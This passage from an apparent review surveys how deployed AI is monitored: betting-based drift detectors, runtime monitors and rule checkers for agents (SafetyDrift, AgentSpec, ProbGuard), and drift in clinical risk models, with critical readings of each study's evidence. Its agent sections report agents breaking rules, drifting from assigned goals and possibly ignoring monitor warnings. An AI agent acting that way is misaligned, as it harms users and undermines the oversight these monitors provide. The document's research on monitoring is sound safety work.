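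The gambler can lose almost all their money during a long period of good performance. At an error rate of 5%, the initial $1 typically shrinks to about a ten-millionth of a dollar over 100 cases. If the error rate then rises to 30%, it takes about another 100 cases just to get back to $1.

The solution is to start a new $1 game at every case and add up the winnings, which is a form of the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. After 1,000 cases, the gambler has put in $1,000 and can't expect to have more than that if nothing is wrong. An alarm at $20,000 therefore gives an average run length of at least 20,000 cases. A false alarm will probably come eventually, but the detector can react much faster to a change that starts long after launch.

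### Ignoring harmless drift

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) applies betting to the size of a model's errors. When the correct answer for a case arrives, the monitor ranks the model's error on that case among its errors on a stored set of earlier cases. If nothing has changed, all ranks are equally likely. If the model is getting worse, large errors become more common, so betting on them makes money.

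This basic test also reacts to harmless changes in the mix of cases. WATCH therefore runs a second test on the inputs alone. When that test detects input drift, WATCH gives more weight to the stored cases that resemble the new ones. For example, if the share of young patients doubles, the stored errors for young patients count about twice as much. The main test then raises an alarm only if the relation between inputs and answers has changed, or if the inputs have changed too much for the weighting to work. An alarm without detected input drift points to concept drift.

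Prinster and colleagues compared WATCH with a basic drift test on data from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US survey of health care use and spending. They changed the mix of people after the first 500 of 3,000 cases and repeated the experiment 200 times. The monitored model gave a range for each prediction, meant to contain the correct answer 90% of the time. After the change, the ranges still met this target, and with the basic method they contained the correct answer more often than before. The drift therefore gave the operator no reason to replace the model, but the basic test still raised alarms. On average, WATCH did not.

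In this experiment, harm means that the model's ranges no longer contain the correct answer often enough. A model could therefore get worse without causing an alarm if its ranges became wider and so less useful. Under WATCH the ranges became narrower, so widening doesn't explain the result.

A second experiment changed the brightness of CIFAR-10 photos. The basic test quickly raised an alarm when the change was mildest and more than half of the photos were unaltered, but WATCH didn't. WATCH raised an alarm when the change was strongest and only 30% of the photos were unaltered. These results are averages of only five repetitions.

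Prinster and colleagues measured how quickly WATCH and the methods of Podkopaev and Ramdas detected harmful concept drift. The change came 100 cases after launch, and each figure is the average number of cases from the change to the alarm over 200 repetitions. They used data from the health survey and on bike rentals and superconducting materials.

| Data | WATCH, at most a 1% chance of any false alarm | Podkopaev and Ramdas, same limit | WATCH, average run length of 20,000 | Podkopaev and Ramdas, same limit |
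|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health survey | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

With a limit on any false alarm, WATCH detected changes three to five times as fast as the older method. With a limit on the average run length, its advantage was 26% on one dataset, 8% on another and nothing on the third. Under the second limit, computing time may be a stronger reason to prefer WATCH. It took under a second per experiment, while the older method, which updates a separate test for every possible starting point, took between 82 and 216 seconds in a similar test.

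Part of the difference in delay probably comes from the information each method used. The older tests recorded only whether the correct answer fell outside the predicted range, while WATCH also used the size of the error. The older tests also needed a separate set of cases to estimate normal performance. The weighting reduces unnecessary alarms but made almost no difference to speed, since the basic test was about as fast as WATCH on all three datasets.

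### Monitoring with few correct answers

WATCH needs the correct answer for every case, which can be expensive or slow to obtain. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few correct answers with many predictions from a second model.

Suppose that, judging by the second model's guesses, the monitored model made errors in 8% of the cases without known answers. On a smaller sample with known answers, the guesses give an error rate of 9%, but the true rate is 12%. Adding the 3-point difference to the 8% gives a corrected estimate of 11% for all cases. This correction removes the second model's average bias, so poor guesses can delay an alarm but don't invalidate the false alarm limit. Good guesses reduce the random variation in the estimate, which allows an earlier alarm.

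In the experiments, each time step brought 1 labeled case and 15 unlabeled ones. The limit on the chance of any false alarm was 25%, much more lenient than the 1% limit in the WATCH experiments. The comparison method was Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, which used only the labeled cases.

| Data and change | Average error rate since launch passes the limit | Alarm using correct answers only | Alarm using guesses as well |
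|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photos with gradually increasing noise | Step 600 | About step 800 | About step 760 |
| Questions to a language model, harder from step 200 | Step 280 | About step 530 | About step 500 |

The guesses shortened the delay between passing the limit and raising an alarm by about 20% for the photos and 12% for the language model. A third method that used no correct answers raised no alarm during the photo experiment.

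Even the faster alarm for the language model came 300 steps after the questions became harder, or 4,800 questions at 16 per step. The average error rate since launch didn't reach the limit until 80 steps after the change, so a better estimate of that average couldn't have removed that part of the delay.

The alarm also came earlier with a better second model. When the monitor decided from recent data how much to rely on the second model's guesses, the alarm came at step 509 with a small model from the Qwen family and at step 450 with OpenAI's larger GPT-4.1. When the monitor always relied on the guesses fully, the alarm with the small model came at step 528, almost as late as without any guesses.

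### Learning what to look for in text and images

Operators monitoring text or images often don't know which change to look for. A monitor that tracks one feature, such as the length of a clinical note, can miss every other kind of change, while one that tracks everything at once reacts slowly to each. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a detector that learns during monitoring what may have changed.

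For each new text or image, the detector goes through these steps:

1. Using only earlier observations, it estimates when a change may have started.
2. It trains a classifier to distinguish observations before that point from those after it.
3. The classifier gives the new observation a score between 0 and 1. The detector subtracts the average score of a stored calibration set from before the change.
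4. The detector adds $1 to the gambler's total and then changes the total by half of the difference in scores. If the new observation scores 0.9 and the calibration average is 0.4, the total grows by 25%.

The detector may change its classifier at any time because it chooses each bet before seeing the next observation. However, the classifier must not learn from the calibration set, because the calibration scores would then no longer be a fair estimate of normal scores.

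The calibration set contained only 30 observations. The guarantee on false alarms becomes exact only as this number grows without limit, so Zhou and colleagues tested small sets in simulations where the data did not change. The average run length fell clearly short of its target only with 10 calibration observations and a target of 10,000. A set of 30 can be enough because the detector needs only an average score from it, not a full description of normal data.

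Those simulations averaged over many calibration sets, but a hospital has only one. If half of all notes have a certain feature, the share in a random set of 30 is typically off by about 9 percentage points. An unlucky set could therefore cause more false alarms than the simulated average.

Zhou and colleagues tested several versions. One used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text or image. Another used a language model to propose yes/no questions about the observations, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. A third combined the two. The comparison monitors used a fixed measure, such as an observation's distance from a typical earlier one. The table shows which versions had the shortest average delays at the same false alarm limit.

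| Data | Change | Fastest versions |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of atmosphere rise from 52% to 88% | Yes/no questions, then the combination |
| Photos of seabirds | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64% | The combination, then yes/no questions |
| Photos of seabirds | White crowns rise from 30% to 95% | The combination, then yes/no questions |
| Clinical notes | The vendor updates the AI system that drafts them | The combination and embeddings |

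On the restaurant reviews, the version with yes/no questions was only slightly slower to detect the change than a monitor given the exact difference between old and new reviews. A fixed monitor based on a written description of the change was surprisingly slow. The description said that reviews would mention atmosphere more often, which poorly matched how the change appeared in the embeddings.

The streams ended 300 observations after the change, or 150 for the clinical notes. If a monitor had not raised an alarm by then, the researchers counted the delay only up to the end of the stream. The recorded average delays of slow monitors are therefore too short, and the true differences between monitors may be larger than measured.

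### A real update to an AI scribe

The clinical notes came from the rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). An AI scribe drafts each note, and a clinician edits and signs it. The monitor analyzed the differences between the draft and the signed version. On 25 February 2026, the vendor updated the scribe without explaining what it had changed. Zhou and colleagues built test streams from 300 notes written in the 60 days before the update and 190 written in the 60 days after.

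All the versions that learned during monitoring detected the update much faster than the fixed monitors did. Embeddings worked better here than yes/no questions, probably because the update changed the overall structure of the drafts rather than one or two features.

The update seems to have been mostly an improvement. In one stream, the share of drafts with unnecessary non-clinical information fell from 93% to 60%. Many clinicians reported that notes were better organised and more precise about medication. The detector reacts to any change, so the hospital can't tell from an alarm alone whether the scribe has become better or worse. The yes/no questions help a person to judge this, and UCSF's AI operations team found the version that uses them more useful for deciding what to do.

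Judging by a language model's answers to one question, the share of notes in which clinicians corrected or improved diagnostic information rose from 38% to 59%. The method selects questions whose answers have changed, which tends to exaggerate such differences. A clinician would have to read the notes to find out whether the drafts had become less accurate about diagnoses.

The same false alarm limit also means less frequent false alarms in a small department, which produces fewer notes. An average run length of 300, which is within the range that Zhou and colleagues tested, would give a department with 300 notes in 60 days about one false alarm every two months. The repeated test streams all came from a single update, so they show how reliably the monitors detected that update, but not how well they would detect the next one.

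### What the measured delays can show

These experiments can show which detector is faster on the same data at the same false alarm limit. But the limit is only a guaranteed maximum, and the actual false alarm rate may be much lower. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, for example, a version with a fixed score went far longer between false alarms than its limit required, but it detected changes more slowly. It would be fairer to set each detector's threshold so that the measured false alarm rates are equal.

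The measured delays don't include any wait for correct answers, which would add its full length to the delay. The researchers also chose when and how the data changed, so the results don't show how often harmful drift occurs or what share of alarms in ordinary use would be real. Measuring these would take records of deployed systems over months or years. None of the experiments measured whether anyone responded to an alarm or how long it took to fix the model.

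## Experiments with monitors that watch AI agents

Researchers can measure prevention as well as detection in experiments with agents. In some experiments, they record real agents doing test tasks and label the runs afterwards. In others, they generate artificial logs and insert faults at a known point. Both methods measure only detection. To measure prevention, researchers must run a monitor that can intervene, then count the violations it stops and measure how much legitimate work is lost.

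### Predicting a violation from earlier steps

The monitor in *SafetyDrift* estimates how likely a run is to break a rule soon. To train and test it, the researchers had Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, attempt 40 tasks in a simulated environment with files, email and other tools. The model attempted each task 5 to 10 times, producing 357 runs that averaged eight steps.

During a run, twelve fixed rules assign the agent one of five risk levels (safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated) based on its data access, its tool use and how reversible its actions are. An agent that reads a password moves to "elevated". If it then sends something over the network that it can't take back, the run counts as a violation, regardless of what it sent.

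The researchers counted how often agents moved from one level to another in a single step across 285 training runs. At the mild level, 74% of steps left the level unchanged, 13% raised it to elevated and 13% led straight to a violation. Applying these rates repeatedly gives a 46% risk of a violation within five steps of the mild level. The risk from the critical level was only 30%, because the mild level was especially common in kinds of task where violations were frequent, while the critical level occurred in all kinds.

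The monitor uses separate probabilities for four kinds of task. In communication tasks, the five-step risk was 85% starting from the mild level and 97% starting from the elevated level. In system administration and debugging, it was below 5% from every level. The monitor raises an alarm when the risk for the current kind of task passes a threshold.

The model has no state for a task that ends safely, so it implies that every agent would eventually break a rule if it kept working. This follows from the model's design and is not a finding about agents, so only the model's estimate of risk over a limited number of steps is useful.

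The researchers tested the monitor on the other 72 runs, 38 with a violation and 34 without, and compared it with two simpler approaches. One, a keyword monitor, flagged any use of a network tool and any code execution involving sensitive data. The other, a model judge, used Claude Haiku to classify the action at each step as a safety violation or not.

| Monitor | Violating runs caught | Safe runs flagged | Time per step |
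|---|---|---|---|
| *SafetyDrift* | 36 of 38 (94.7%) | 4 of 34 (11.8%) | under 0.01 ms |
| Keywords | 17 of 38 (44.7%) | 19 of 34 (55.9%) | under 0.01 ms |
| Judge, current action only | 20 of 38 (52.6%) | 13 of 34 (38.2%) | 588 ms |
| Judge, with the three latest actions | 22 of 38 (57.9%) | 16 of 34 (47.1%) | 646 ms |

The Markov monitor raised alarms 3.7 steps before the violation on average. According to the paper, this was 1.8 times as much warning as the judges gave, which implies that they gave about two steps. The keyword monitor could react only once the agent used a dangerous tool, which was often too late.

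The monitor's time in the table covers only looking up the risk. The fixed rules couldn't classify the action in 15% of steps, so a language model had to do it. If that model took as long as the judge, the average would rise to almost 90 milliseconds per step.

### How much the kind of task explains

A much simpler monitor that flagged every communication and data-handling run before its first step would have done about as well. It would have caught 180 of the 186 violating runs (97%) and flagged 20 of the 171 safe ones (12%), because all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs contained a violation, compared with 6 of the 157 runs in the two technical categories.

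The researchers kept the proportions of categories and outcomes the same in the test set, so it should have contained about 36 violating and 4 safe runs of these two kinds. The Markov monitor flagged exactly those numbers of runs. The kind of task clearly predicted violations in this environment, but the test gives almost no evidence that the steps within a run improved the prediction. A version of the monitor that also used the previous risk level produced identical results, which is consistent with the monitor relying on the kind of task. A more informative test would measure how well the monitor separates the 80 violating data-handling runs from the 20 safe ones.

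The labels also favoured the Markov monitor over the judges because they came from the same twelve rules that the monitor uses. Those rules ignore the content of a message, so a run counted as a violation even if the agent removed all personal details from a summary before emailing it. A judge that correctly considered the email harmless would have been marked wrong. The judges' low scores may therefore partly reflect a different definition of a violation.

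### Watching the mix of actions

A monitor can also look for changes in the mix of an agent's actions without judging any single action. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) describes a simulation at the Santander banking group that compared such a monitor with one that only counted forbidden actions. The first monitor used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far the current mix had moved from the expected one.

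The simulated agents were simple decision rules, not language models. They chose among eight kinds of action, one of which was forbidden. The monitors received 400 decisions at each of 300 steps. Half of the 200 episodes contained drift. The researchers set both thresholds so that at most 5% of the episodes without drift caused an alarm.

The divergence monitor raised an alarm a median of 65 steps before forbidden actions exceeded 10% of all actions, compared with 12 steps for the counter. But the researchers had designed the drift so that for the first 70 steps it changed only how often the agents chose each permitted action, which left the counter nothing to detect. Forbidden actions became more common after that. If they had increased from the start, most of the difference between the monitors would probably have disappeared.

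De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues claim only that this kind of monitor can warn earlier when drift changes the mix of actions before it causes a visible violation. They don't expect the size of the effect to carry over to real systems, and they note that the monitor can miss any harm that leaves the measured proportions unchanged.

Another limitation is that in the simulation, every shift in the mix of permitted actions later led to violations. A real agent's mix also shifts when users bring new tasks, and the 5% limit doesn't cover false alarms from such shifts.

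A second simulation in the same paper illustrates why an operator may need to monitor totals. Two hundred credit-scoring components assessed two equally creditworthy groups. One group had short credit histories, which made estimates of its creditworthiness less certain. Each component treated applicants with the same estimate alike, so it always passed its own fairness check. But the components also marked applicants down for uncertainty, and the gap in approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points.

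When a monitor of the overall gap could restrict the components, it held the gap at 5.2 points, just above the limit of 5. That monitor received immediate, exact measurements of the gap, which a bank is unlikely to have. The researchers also didn't estimate how much business the restrictions would lose.

### Combining many measurements

*Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) describes adaptive multi-dimensional monitoring, a method that combines about 15 measurements, such as response time, cost and user feedback, into five scores. The scores cover efficiency, robustness, safety, user experience and economic impact. The method raises an alarm if one score moves too far from its recent average or if the combination of all five is unusual.

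The method judges the combination of scores using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the scores normally move together. If efficiency and safety usually rise and fall together, a rise in efficiency with a drop in safety gives a large distance, even if neither change would be unusual alone.

Shukla generated artificial logs of agents doing three kinds of office work and inserted four kinds of fault, such as an agent departing from its assigned goal. Shukla ran each experiment ten times. The table compares the full method with its two parts and with fixed thresholds.

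| Method | Average delay for goal drift | False positive rate for goal drift | False positive rate when catching 95% of all faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5.6 s | 0.9% | 7.5% |
| Recent averages only | 9.8 s | 2.8% | 12.2% |
| Combination only | 10.1 s | 3.1% | 10.4% |
| Fixed thresholds | 12.3 s | 4.5% | 18.6% |

The full method did best in every column, but its false positive rate of 0.9% doesn't hold at a setting that catches nearly all faults. When faults developed gradually, catching 90% of them meant flagging 10% of normal cases. Some of the reported delays are also inconsistent. In the table, the delay for goal drift is 6.7 seconds shorter than with fixed thresholds, but the text gives a reduction of 2.3 to 3.9 seconds across all kinds of fault.

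Shukla also collected 8,400 events from a real office assistant over two weeks, and two people labelled the anomalies. Shukla reports no separate results for these events, so the measured advantage is based on the artificial logs.

### Stopping a run that will fail

Developers often use a second model, called a verifier, to score each step of an agent's work. A low score suggests that the final answer will be wrong, but a long run gives many opportunities for a false alarm. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that limits the false alarm rate over the whole run. The researchers tested how well it detects wrong answers and suggest detecting policy violations only as a future use.

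The method has four steps:

1. The operator collects runs with verifier scores and known outcomes, and divides them into two sets.
2. On the first set, a simple classifier learns how much more likely a sequence of scores is in a failed run than in a successful one.
3. On the second set, the operator records the highest value that this ratio reaches in each successful run, and chooses a threshold that few of them exceed.
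4. In use, the monitor updates the ratio after every step and raises an alarm if it passes the threshold.

The ratio corresponds to the gambler's money in a test by betting. If the operator knew the ratio exactly, they could use Ville's inequality to set the threshold without a second set of runs. But the operator has to estimate the ratio, so that threshold sometimes results in too many false alarms.

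The experiments used three agents and six sets of mathematics and general questions. On one set, with the false positive rate limited to 40%, the method caught 78% of the failing runs and flagged 31% of the successful ones. Applying a cut-off directly to the verifier's scores caught 84% of the failing runs but flagged 60% of the successful ones, which exceeded the limit.

Stopping flagged runs saves computation but also loses correct answers. On a set of mathematics problems, it reduced the text the agent generated by 16% and lowered the agent's accuracy from 57% to 49%. Skipping a random 16% of the problems would have saved about as much and left accuracy at 48%, so the monitor added little here. At best, stopping flagged runs reportedly kept 90% of the original accuracy with 80% of the text.

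The guarantee holds only if the recorded runs resemble those in use. A low limit also requires many successful runs in the second set, at least

n = ln(δ) / ln(1 − α)

where α is the permitted false positive rate and δ is the chance that an unlucky sample makes the true rate higher. Sadhuka and colleagues set α to nine-tenths of the overall limit and δ to the remaining tenth. An overall limit of 1% then takes 765 successful runs, and a limit of 0.1% takes about 10,200. With fewer, the method never raises an alarm.

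### Checking a rule before each action

When operators know which actions to forbid, they can write rules for a blocking monitor. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, developed a small language for such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. A rule for an agent with access to a bank account might read:

- Trigger: the agent is about to transfer money.
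- Check: the recipient is not a family member.
- Response: ask the user to approve the transfer.

Other responses are to stop the run, carry out a prepared action instead, or have the agent's language model reconsider. A change in the environment can also trigger a rule, for example when a self-driving car detects a red light.

Wang and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated household robot with dangerous instructions such as pouring water onto a laptop. The robot carried out none of these instructions with the rules in place, compared with between 0% and 79% without them, depending on the type of hazard. The rules also slightly reduced the share of harmless tasks it completed, from 58.6% to 54.3%, a relative drop of about 7%.

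In a second test, an agent that writes and runs programs received 750 risky instructions. It wrote a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. In two of the 25 categories, however, the researchers found that the programs didn't contain the requested fault. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91%, which matches the paper's claim of over 90%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, considered 17% harmless, and let those run. They had no separate set of harmless programming tasks, so the test doesn't measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary work.

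Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested, which probably improved the results. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a tenth of the examples and tested them on the rest. These rules flagged 87% of the risky code. For the robot, 96% of the flagged cases were dangerous, but the rules missed 29% of the dangerous cases. One rule banned pouring altogether, which would stop the robot from watering plants. Another did not flag heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe.

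Checking the conditions took about 3 milliseconds for the programming agent and 1 millisecond for the robot. Whole runs took about 25 and 10 seconds respectively, so the checks hardly slowed the agents down. A rule that requires approval also adds the time the user takes to respond.

### Intervening before the forbidden step

ProbGuard, earlier called Pro2Guard, intervenes when its Markov model predicts too high a risk that a run will become unsafe. Wang tested it on a simulated household robot controlled by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The monitor either stopped the run or sent GPT-4o-mini a warning that included the rule and the predicted risk.

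| Response | Intervenes if the chance of staying safe is below | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the run | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the run | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the run | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the run | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest setting, stopping runs prevented 94% of the unsafe ones but also lost 82% of the completed tasks. Blocking a random 82% of runs before they started would have lost just as many completed tasks and prevented 82% of the unsafe runs, so using the predictions improved prevention by only 12 percentage points.

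Warnings gave a better balance, preventing 65% of the unsafe runs and preserving 80% of the completed tasks, because the agent could change its plan and continue. But the agent may ignore a warning, so warnings are unsuitable where even one violation would be unacceptable.

AgentSpec's rules caused a much smaller drop in completed work in their household test, because they could stop the robot at the dangerous step. The two tests measured completed work differently, so the exact figures aren't comparable.

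Wang also tested ProbGuard on driving software that doesn't use a language model. With the threshold at 30%, the monitor gave no false alarms on safe drives from six scenarios. At 50% the false positive rate was 75%, and at 70% it was 100%. The 70% threshold gave the earliest warning, almost 39 seconds before a collision, but alarms at that setting didn't indicate danger because every safe drive also triggered one.

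At the 30% threshold, the average warning time in seven dangerous scenarios ranged from 0.01 to 15.8 seconds, and in three it was under one second. Each check took about 0.1 seconds, so the shortest warning would have come too late to use. Checks for the household robot took less than 0.05 seconds because the system had calculated the risk for every state beforehand.

Wang estimated the probabilities from only 30 recorded runs per scenario. By the paper's own calculation, an operator needs at least 185 runs, and often many more, to be 95% confident that a predicted probability is within 10 percentage points of the true one.

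### What artificial faults and small tests can show

Inserting a fault makes it easy to measure how long a monitor takes to detect it, but a large fault makes any detector look good. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) simulated 17 agents and measured how far a numerical summary of each agent's reasoning moved from its baseline. The monitor caught all seven agents with inserted drift and flagged none of the other ten. However, the summaries for those seven had moved 3.3 to 8.3 times as far as the threshold. Faults closer to the threshold would have been a more useful test.

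The study also shows how a small mistake in setting a threshold can cause many false alarms. For the highest-risk agents, the monitor compares the average of 500 baseline runs with the average of the latest 100. One common way to set the threshold is to split the 500 runs in half and measure how much the two averages differ. But an average of 100 runs varies more than an average of 250, so this threshold is too low. It flagged about 90% of normal agents in this group instead of the intended 5%. Narayanan and Nagaraj corrected this by setting the threshold with samples of 500 and 100 runs.

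Even a correctly set threshold may perform worse in real use than in simulation, because simulated normal behaviour is usually too regular. If the simulation draws normal runs from the same distribution as the baseline, it contains no new types of customer, no software updates and no yearly audits. The measured false positive rate then doesn't account for some of the most likely causes of false alarms.

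Small samples also leave false positive rates very uncertain. If a monitor flags none of ten normal agents, its true false positive rate could be as high as 26%. The four false alarms among 34 safe runs in *SafetyDrift* are compatible with a rate anywhere from 5% to 27%. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.1%, a researcher needs about 3,000 harmless runs with no false alarms.

Test sets with similar numbers of safe and unsafe runs also make alarms look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. In the *SafetyDrift* test, 36 of the 40 alarms were real, because more than half of the runs contained a violation. If only 1% of runs contained one, the same monitor would raise about 12 false alarms for each real one. The lowest false positive rate above zero in these experiments, Shukla's 0.9%, would produce about 9,000 false alarms in a million harmless runs.

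Most of these experiments also covered short tasks or brief simulations, so they provide little evidence about agents that work for months while their tools, users and underlying models change. Research on this is scarce. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified by main subject 262 papers on validating AI agents, and found 105 on how agents behave but only 14 on whether a system's validation remains valid over time.

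## Long-term observation of deployed AI systems

Records of systems in ordinary use can show how often drift occurs and how long people take to notice it, which experiments with inserted changes cannot. But nobody records when a real change begins, and correct answers are often missing. A system and its users may also change at the same time. Researchers have followed clinical risk scores and hosted language models despite these difficulties.

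### Sepsis alerts during the first COVID-19 wave

The Epic Sepsis Model, which many US hospitals use, estimates a patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused these alerts because nurses said there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked whether the number of alerts had risen. They used the same threshold at all 24 hospitals and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

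| Week starting, in days from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| –21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The share of patients with an alert more than doubled from three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it. Part of this rise came from cancelled operations, which left the hospitals with fewer and sicker patients. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have had an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14%. The rest of the rise reflects additional alerts, as staff received 43% more alerts a day for 35% fewer patients.

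Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct. The rise in alerts could have come from a model failing on a new disease or from one correctly recognising sicker patients. Even a correct alert might have prompted the wrong response, because many hospitals designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections.

By a rough estimate from the published figures, a simple monitor could have raised an alarm one to two weeks before Michigan's pause. In the eight weeks before the first case, the weekly share averaged 9.0%, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. In the week starting on day 7, it was 10.6%, more than three standard deviations higher, so a weekly check would have raised the alarm on day 14. A single hospital's figures vary more than the total for 24, so its own monitor might have needed longer.

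### Accuracy over several years

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) includes the outcome data that the sepsis study lacked. It examines an algorithm that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate each veteran's risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. The data covered about 5.5 million veterans a year. The researchers used the original formula to recalculate the December scores for five years, including years before the algorithm came into use in 2019. They counted the 10% of veterans with the highest scores as flagged.

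| Scores from December | Veterans with the outcome | Share of them flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 48% | 18.3% |
| 2017 | 3.9% | 48% | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 47% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 50% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 48% | 14.3% |

The fall in precision from 18.3% to 14.3% corresponds to about 18,000 more false positives a year. But the algorithm hardly got worse at identifying the right people. Even if it had caught the same share of cases in 2020 as in 2016, the lower base rate alone would have reduced precision to 14.4%. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than one without it, also remained stable. AUC doesn't depend on how common the outcome is. However, the predicted probabilities became less accurate for the veterans at highest risk.

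Kolla and colleagues link the drift mainly to the pandemic, but the timing fits only partly. The largest yearly drop came between the 2018 and 2019 scores, and the 90 days after December 2019 ended in March 2020, so the first wave can have affected only the end of that period. Their two shorter comparisons, 2016 to 2018 and 2019 to 2020, leave out the drop between 2018 and 2019. Because each veteran has only one score per year, the month in which the change began can't be determined from the data.

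A summary figure can stay nearly constant while the group it describes changes. Several offices at the agency track the share of high-risk veterans who receive palliative care, which was 2.9% for the 2018 scores and 2.8% for the 2020 scores. Over the same period, the share of these palliative care patients who neither went to hospital nor died within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%, though some patients with neither outcome may still have needed the care.

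A model can improve on one measure while getting worse on another. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replayed six years of emergency visits through a model trained on data from 2016 and 2017. The model's AUC rose from 0.860 in training to an average of 0.875, but its average daily error in predicting how many beds the hospital would need grew from 0.04 to 7.4. Performance declined mainly between 2020 and 2022. Retraining every six months raised the average AUC to 0.893, and retraining every three months brought no further gain.

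An apparent decline in a model's performance may also come from a different mix of patients. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports a modest drop in AUC when a hospital put a model that predicts deaths after surgery into live use. The original data included outpatients, while the new study covered inpatients. Outpatients rarely die after surgery and are easy to rank as low-risk, so leaving them out can reduce the AUC of an unchanged model.

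### When acting on an alert changes the outcome

Hospitals use risk scores to prevent the outcomes the scores predict. Suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 patients a 40% risk of dangerously low blood pressure. Staff treat 800 of them, and the treatment halves the risk. Low blood pressure then occurs in 160 treated and 80 untreated patients, or 24% of the total. A monitor that compares this with the predicted 40% will indicate that the model overestimates risk, and more effective treatment will make the model look worse. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe such a model as a victim of its own success. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the model may learn that such patients are at low risk, and staff may stop treating them.

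The opposite error is harder to notice. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. These patients don't get ECMO and die, so the prediction looks accurate. After retraining, the model predicts a 0% chance. If ECMO has since improved enough to save some of these patients, the hospital's records won't show it, because these patients aren't offered ECMO.

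One remedy is to monitor only untreated patients, whose outcomes the treatment hasn't changed. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, worked out when this is valid. The monitor must compare patients with the same predicted risk, because untreated patients mostly have low scores. In the example, 80 of the 200 untreated patients develop low blood pressure, matching the predicted 40%. The method works if, among patients with the same score, staff choose whom to treat for reasons unrelated to any risk the score misses.

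Doctors often know more than the model, however, and treat the patients who look sickest. The rate among untreated patients might then be 30% instead of 40%. Feng and colleagues prove that the monitor can still detect a change if this gap stays constant, because it can compare later rates with the initial 30%. But if doctors gradually change how they select patients, the rate among the untreated can change even when the model is as accurate as before.

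High trust in a model also slows detection. If staff treat 98% of flagged patients instead of 80%, the number left untreated falls from 200 to 20 in every 1,000, so collecting the same amount of evidence takes ten times as long. If they treat all flagged patients, this method provides no evidence about high-risk patients.

A hospital can get better evidence by randomly assigning some wards to use the model and others to work without it. This measures whether the model helps patients, but Balcarcel and colleagues point out that such trials are expensive, can take years and may be unethical. A cheaper step is to record how often staff follow the model's advice. If they usually do, a drop in apparent accuracy may mean the model is helping patients. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) recommends deciding at the start which causal question the monitor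 should answer, because this determines whether ordinary records are enough or the hospital has to intervene to get the data.

Monitors that block AI agents' actions create a similar gap in the evidence, because nobody can observe whether a blocked action would have caused harm.

### What recalls and safety reports miss

Official safety records cover many more systems than the hospital studies, but in much less detail. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices authorised in the US up to August 2024. They searched for each device in the FDA's database of problem reports and in safety notices from 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices (4.8%), a median of 458 days after authorisation.

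The study doesn't give the date each fault began, so the 458 days don't measure how long detection took. A fault may have existed from the first day or arrived with a software update a week before the recall. Many of the recalls may also have had little to do with AI. Among devices that combine software with hardware, 12.1% were recalled, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices.

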